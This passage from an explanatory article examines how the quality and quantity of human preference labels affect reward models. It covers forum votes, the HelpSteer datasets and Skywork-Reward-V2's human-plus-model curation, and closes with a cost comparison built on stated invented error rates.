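Part of the explanation is that a model can stop gaining accuracy from easy shortcuts, such as favoring longer replies, which tend to get more votes. Early in training, the reward model was right about 82% of the forum pairs where the longer reply had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising. To predict when a shorter reply will win, the model has to use something other than length, possibly correctness. Scores depended less on length when the model was larger or had been trained on more data.

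The model also doesn't have to learn facts from the votes. It was already trained on a great deal of text, so the votes may only need to teach it that correct answers tend to win. Two results fit this explanation. Training on mathematics votes alone worked nearly as well as training on votes from every subject, and scores on knowledge tests improved mostly in the largest model, which had presumably already learned the most facts.

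Wang and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena. A user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred an answer with a false proof that it does. The reward model scored the other answer higher, which gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13.

If this explanation is right, votes should help least with popular myths, where the voters are wrong and the model may have learned the same mistake. None of the tests measures this. A planted error is usually a change to a correct answer, so a model with ordinary knowledge can often detect it. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that Stack Overflow votes didn't separate secure code from insecure code.

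### Was the forum already a filter?

Stack Exchange has stricter moderation than the other two sites, and Wang and colleagues tested whether that mattered. They used an existing reward model to remove pairs in which it scored the rejected reply higher. This raised the RewardBench score for Quora from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the score for Stack Exchange only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Moderators and voters on Stack Exchange may already have done most of the filtering, in which case the 15 million pairs had been selected even though they were unchecked.

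The filter may also have passed on its own preferences. Models trained on either filtered dataset scored about 85%, as one would expect if the filter mattered more than the forum. The researchers also trained models on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected, without changing the labels. These models scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their verdicts would give 80% to 84%. The rejected pairs were therefore consistent enough to teach a clear preference, opposite to the one the benchmark rewards. The researchers concluded that filtering with a reward model keeps the pairs whose labels match that model's preferences, and argued against treating the rest as noise.

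The size of the vote gap mattered less than SHP's advice suggests, and its effect depended on the test. On RewardBench, training on pairs that differed by one or two votes gave 79.9% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for pairs that differed by at least 11. On RM-Bench, the narrow gaps did better, with 75.2% compared with 71.1% for the wide ones.

Training on the forum data first also made later training on better data more effective. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% on a set of hard knowledge questions after training on about 7,000 curated comparisons alone, and 75.0% when it had trained on the forum data first. With about 800,000 comparisons from another collection, starting with the forum data added only 0.3 points.

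### Small datasets with careful raters

Those 7,000 comparisons came from HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA built on the opposite principle. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated every response for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. If their helpfulness scores were far apart, two more people rated it. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

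The HelpSteer2 paper trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and compared the results on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. Open Assistant, which volunteers labeled, led to a score of 79.1%, and HH-RLHF, which has more than ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, led to 73.9%. The model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response, scored 66.1%.

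Label quality explains only part of these 2024 results. Stronger models wrote HelpSteer2's responses, and its raters scored five qualities separately, which gives a reward model more information than a single choice does. Part of the rise in agreement also comes from the researchers keeping the three ratings that agreed most.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.94 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer. The researchers suggest that factual accuracy matters more once every answer is coherent. But in a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers let their overall impression of an answer influence their judgments of its facts, and the same habit would produce a high correlation in HelpSteer2.

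Better labels didn't guarantee a more truthful model either. On TruthfulQA, the starting model scored 60.3%. DPO on HelpSteer2 raised this to 63.2%, but RLHF with a reward model trained on the same dataset lowered it to 56.3%. The researchers suspect that RLHF hurt because few of the prompts were multiple-choice questions.

HelpSteer3-Preference expanded a careful project, drawing on more than 6,400 raters and collecting over four times as many comparisons as the HelpSteer2 version it followed. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of the dataset. JudgeBench, the other test in the table, measures how well a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

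| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 version | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

Training on four times as much data raised scores by about one point on RM-Bench and almost not at all on JudgeBench. Training on either part of the new dataset alone worked better than training on both together. A different company had recruited the multilingual raters, and the prompts they worked with came from an older source, so the two parts may reflect conflicting standards.

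### People and models curating together

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, from the company Skywork AI, combines both approaches. The company's researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, curated them in two stages, and used 26 million of them for their main models.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled pairs, using a search engine whenever a label depended on facts. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as guides. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found the human-labeled pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

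The second stage, which needed no further human checking, began with training a separate reward model on only the human-checked data. The researchers then used this model, the best model from the first stage and a group of LLM judges to decide which of the remaining labels to trust.

In an ablation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than it had been at the start, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. Similarly, training on every popular public dataset at once gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

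An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The number of pairs understates the work that curation took, because selecting them depended on models trained on the project's human labels.

Another ablation tested what the annotators contributed. The same people curated three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model had an average score of 71.0.

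| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and full instructions | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before curation, scores from the three sets were within 0.6 points of one another, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to be. People who only read the two answers added little. In a related test, curation by language models without human examples added 0.1.

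The finished eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% on the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, while Skywork's earlier model of the same size scored 69.9%. This is some of the better evidence that curation helps a reward model recognize true answers, although the new model also trained on far more data.

Flipping the discarded labels also helped, in contrast to most results in PrefCleanBench. This filter may have been more accurate, since the researchers checked the flipped labels and found 92% agreement. They warn that not every discarded pair was mislabeled.

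Each annotated pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At those prices, the human labels would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000, not counting the unpaid work of the researchers who helped.

### Why the studies disagree

More uncurated data helped in the forum experiment but not in Skywork's, probably because the labels came from different sources. Skywork used all the human-labeled pairs in its first stage, so the 12 million pairs it added later had mostly machine-made labels. LLM judges share biases, so adding more of their labels repeats the same errors. Forum votes come from many people, whose mistakes are more likely to differ. Skywork's reward model had also already been trained on a good dataset, so it had less left to learn.

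The tests also measure different things. RM-Bench counts a pair as easy if the correct answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one, and as hard if the reverse is true. NVIDIA's English reward model scored 92.1% on easy pairs and 71.1% on hard ones, while the multilingual model scored 86.5% and 80.0%. The multilingual model therefore led overall because style influenced it less.

But the datasets ranked in the opposite order on Arena Hard, a test with an LLM judge. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each reward model, the English one led to a much higher score (87.0% against 69.8%). Arena Hard may reward the style that RM-Bench penalizes, or the English data may have helped in other ways.

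"Quality" also has several meanings. In PUGC's quantity test, it meant clear and insightful writing, and it hardly mattered. In HelpSteer2, it meant agreement between raters, and in Skywork's annotation rules, it included fact-checking. A dataset can improve by one of these standards and get worse by another.

Selecting for agreement, for instance, can remove the raters who noticed an error. In the earlier example, 30% of raters check facts and a confident falsehood wins 56% of votes. If five raters compare each pair and only the three who agree most are kept, those three are always unanimous, but the falsehood wins 61% of pairs.

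Filtering can also remove the hard cases. Lin and colleagues found that dropping pairs with small reward gaps could improve a model overall, even with less training data. Many of those pairs are probably uninformative near-ties, but others may be the most useful for training a reward model, such as two fluent answers that differ in a single number. Skywork's annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Its researchers acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

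### The same money spent two ways

Suppose a developer has $7,000 and can buy labels at either end of Skywork's price range. That buys 70,000 unchecked labels at $0.10 each or 10,000 checked ones at $0.70 each. The error rates below are invented.

| Kind of error | 70,000 unchecked labels | 10,000 checked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% flipped; worth 11,200 clean labels | 5% flipped; worth 8,100 clean labels |
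| Biased | 30% of raters check facts; falsehood wins 56% | 90% of raters check facts; falsehood wins 8% |

The first row multiplies the number of labels by (1 − 2e)². If errors are random, the unchecked labels are the better purchase, even though they are wrong six times as often. They stop being better only when more than about 33% of them are randomly flipped. They also cover more prompts, which the calculation doesn't include.

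The second row is based on the same assumption as before, that 80% of raters who don't check prefer the falsehood. Most of the 70,000 unchecked labels would then favor the falsehood, and the standard error is so small (0.2 percentage points) that the result looks beyond doubt. With a hundred checked labels, which cost $70, a majority would almost certainly favor the true answer.

A developer seldom knows which row applies but can find out cheaply. Spending $700 on 1,000 checked labels leaves enough for 63,000 unchecked ones. If the developer sorts the pairs into ten kinds, such as medical questions or requests for code, each kind gets 100 checked labels to compare with the unchecked ones. Where the two agree, the unchecked labels are probably safe to use. Where they favor opposite responses, the developer can discard the unchecked labels or pay for more checked ones.

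Skywork's researchers recommend a similar mixture. Their example lists 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 LLM labels at $0.05 and several million automatic checks at $0.01, which together cost more than its stated budget of $50,000. That budget would cover the human labels plus 200,000 LLM labels and 1.5 million automatic checks.

A small audit can still miss a narrow bias. If one in twenty medical questions involves a popular myth, only about five of the 100 checked medical labels will be about a myth. Even if the cheap labels are wrong on all five, the developer could easily mistake these errors for ordinary noise.
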